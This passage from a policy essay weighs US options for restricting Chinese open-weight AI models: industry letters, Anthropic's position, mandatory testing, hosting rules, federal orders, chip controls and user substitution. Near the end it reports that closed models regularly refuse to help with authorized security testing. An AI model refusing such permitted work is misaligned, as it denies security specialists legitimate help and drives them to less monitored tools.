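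Nearly 200 American startups wrote to President Trump to oppose a ban, warning that it would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for targeted safeguards instead (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026). The price differences described earlier make the warning about costs credible, but the number of failures is a forecast by companies with a stake in the outcome. Larger companies may find it easier to adjust. DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model would take six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

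A larger industry letter followed on July 24, backed by Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models. It eventually had more than 230 signatories, according to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web software Drupal. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control.

Supporters of open models also worry about dependence on a few suppliers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses must rent essential tools from a handful of companies. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly such a supplier can disappear. Opponents of a ban also argue that attackers abroad would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

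Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

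Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release.

Some supporters of open models also accept testing. AI Frontiers would allow mandatory outside evaluation before release if necessary, and dri.es makes developers responsible for testing. The harder disagreement is over what should happen to a model that does badly.

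### Testing models above a capability threshold

Mandatory testing above a capability threshold is the closest equivalent to regulating chemicals by class. If users switched from one frontier model to an equally capable one from another company, the rule would still apply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds this easier to justify legally than a rule based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm. But it notes that large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small open-source teams, and says AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

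The comparison with chemicals has limits. A model's capability, unlike a chemical's structure, has to be established by testing, and it can grow after release. If a factory stops making a banned flame retardant, furniture makers eventually run out, but a single copy of a model can be used and duplicated indefinitely. Testing therefore has to happen before the weights are published, which requires the developer's cooperation. Amodei concedes that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

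*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes to win that cooperation by making American safety rules a condition of access to the US market. This gives the government less leverage over developers who give their models away, because market access matters more to those who sell a hosted service or charge large customers for a license. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, both use Chinese models but told investigators they had paid the developers nothing.

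Critics also object that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because attackers can remove them. MacCarthy replies that further training can remove safeguards from closed models too. But the provider of a closed model can monitor that training and cut off the customer. A better answer is to test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, since attackers can use that version.

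### Duties on the companies that host models

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government test Chinese models and publish the results, turn the tests into standards, and then restrict models based on the evidence. The standards would mainly target companies that offer models to others, such as cloud providers and coding platforms.

These companies do little testing now. Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. It now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, and it leaves testing them to the customer. A rule that hosts could offer only tested models would resemble REACH's "no data, no market" principle but, unlike REACH, would need someone to check the results before a model was offered.

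Government testing can be quick. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, who wrote the proposal, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The proposal estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year. CAISI's parent agency can issue only voluntary standards, but government contracts can make them binding, as happened with its guidance on protecting sensitive information.

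Just Security would measure both how easily attackers can hijack a model and its "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Political bias may be a good reason not to buy a model, but it is a different problem from hacking ability. A standard that combined the two could exclude a Chinese model that was safer than its American rivals, and would support the charge of protectionism.

American law makes it easier to restrict hosting a model than downloading one. Stout explains that placing a company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, limits what Americans may export to it but does not stop them from downloading its published models. The government would also have trouble using emergency economic powers to ban a free model file, because those powers exempt informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block parts of the TikTok restrictions. The Commerce Department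 has separate powers over technology services from foreign adversaries, which it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. Just Security argues that the department could use these powers to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models.

### What Washington has done

The federal government has restricted one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in government systems, but has not banned private use of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order, made public in October, that requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, but exempts national security systems.

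The order names only DeepSeek, so a contractor could switch to Alibaba's Qwen, much as manufacturers replaced BPA with BPS. According to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the No Adversarial AI Act would prevent that substitution by banning all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems. Congress has not passed the bill. Because it bans models by country of origin, it would exclude harmless Chinese models and permit models from elsewhere that are as dangerous as the ones it bans.

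Both measures depend on knowing which model is inside a product. IANS reports that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and that this became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models behind a product, much as California's furniture labels disclose flame retardants. They also urged the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

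A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts chips instead. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also tightens controls on chip shipments to five countries, including Thailand. The rule could slow the development of future Chinese models, but it leaves existing ones in use. It may also cause substitution of its own. Stout cites a study of American export controls from 2007. Those controls reduced targeted imports in the short term but also led affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the controlled technologies.

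### Giving users a better alternative

Regulators can also offer displaced users what Gomes calls "governed alternatives", such as subsidized access to models on monitored cloud services. This would keep more use where auditors can see it, although Gomes prefers to leave weights open and build safeguards into the chips that run them. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without such alternatives, people are likely to move to unapproved tools and foreign providers. In a 2025 survey that Gomes cites, 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This suggests that bans don't fully stop use, but the figure includes organizations that only suspected it and does not measure how much use continued.

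At the test costs given earlier, a subsidy would need to cover about 81% of the price of Claude Opus 4.8 to match GLM-5.2. Cheaper American models would need less, but price is not the only reason companies choose Chinese models. Airbnb customizes Qwen and runs it on servers in the United States, which it could not do with a closed model, even a subsidized one. The House chairmen therefore want American companies to develop competitive open-weight models. Such models would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but their weights could not be recalled either.

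Mishcon de Reya reports that closed models regularly refuse to help with authorized security testing, so security specialists run open-weight models locally. It suggests tiered access, in which vetted users get fewer restrictions and are accountable for what they do. This would remove a legitimate reason to leave monitored services.

### Estimating where users will go

Before imposing a burden, regulators could estimate which models users would switch to and test those models, as an alternatives assessment does for chemicals. The essay on dri.es similarly proposes that a government take the extreme step of blocking a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country or distribution channel.

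AI substitutes change much faster than chemical ones. An assessment completed just before the suspension of Fable 5 would have missed GLM-5.2, which came out days later. Regulators would have to update the assessment with each major release. Attackers also complicate it because they may prefer a model for the weaknesses that make it dangerous, whereas a furniture maker has no similar reason to want a more toxic flame retardant.

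### Hosted use and private copies

How far a rule can reach depends mainly on where the model runs:

| Where people use the model | Whom an American rule can bind | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer's own service | American companies that route traffic to it | users who connect directly |
| American cloud or model platform | the host | users who move to a foreign host |
| Company's own servers in the United States | the company, through contracts and procurement rules | models that the company has renamed or altered |
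| Product built on a Chinese model | the seller | models that the seller does not disclose |
| Private copy | the user, if authorities can find them | most use |

Premise 5 is therefore mostly false for ordinary commercial use and mostly true for private copies. Suppose the government withdrew every frontier model and 80% of the lost use moved to untested substitutes. Total harm would rise if those substitutes were more than 1.25 times as harmful as frontier models. If a hosting rule moved 60% of that displaced use to tested substitutes half as harmful as frontier models, and the rest went to untested ones, the untested ones would have to be more than about 2.4 times as harmful as frontier models for total harm to rise.

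This calculation may overstate the benefit, because a hosting rule mainly affects ordinary businesses, for whom the substitutes are probably only a little more harmful. It would miss many of the malicious users who could do the most damage. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on use by American companies would not have stopped that attacker.

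MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous models could still hinder attackers, because they need somewhere to download the weights and servers to run them. This is more convincing for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even if each were compressed to half a byte, they would take 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Most people would have to rent data-center hardware to run the model at a useful speed, and American cloud companies could refuse them. But smaller models run on personal computers, and a foreign cloud company could host the large ones. Governments outside the United States and China may be reluctant to stop that hosting, since open-weight models give them a fallback if they lose access to American models.
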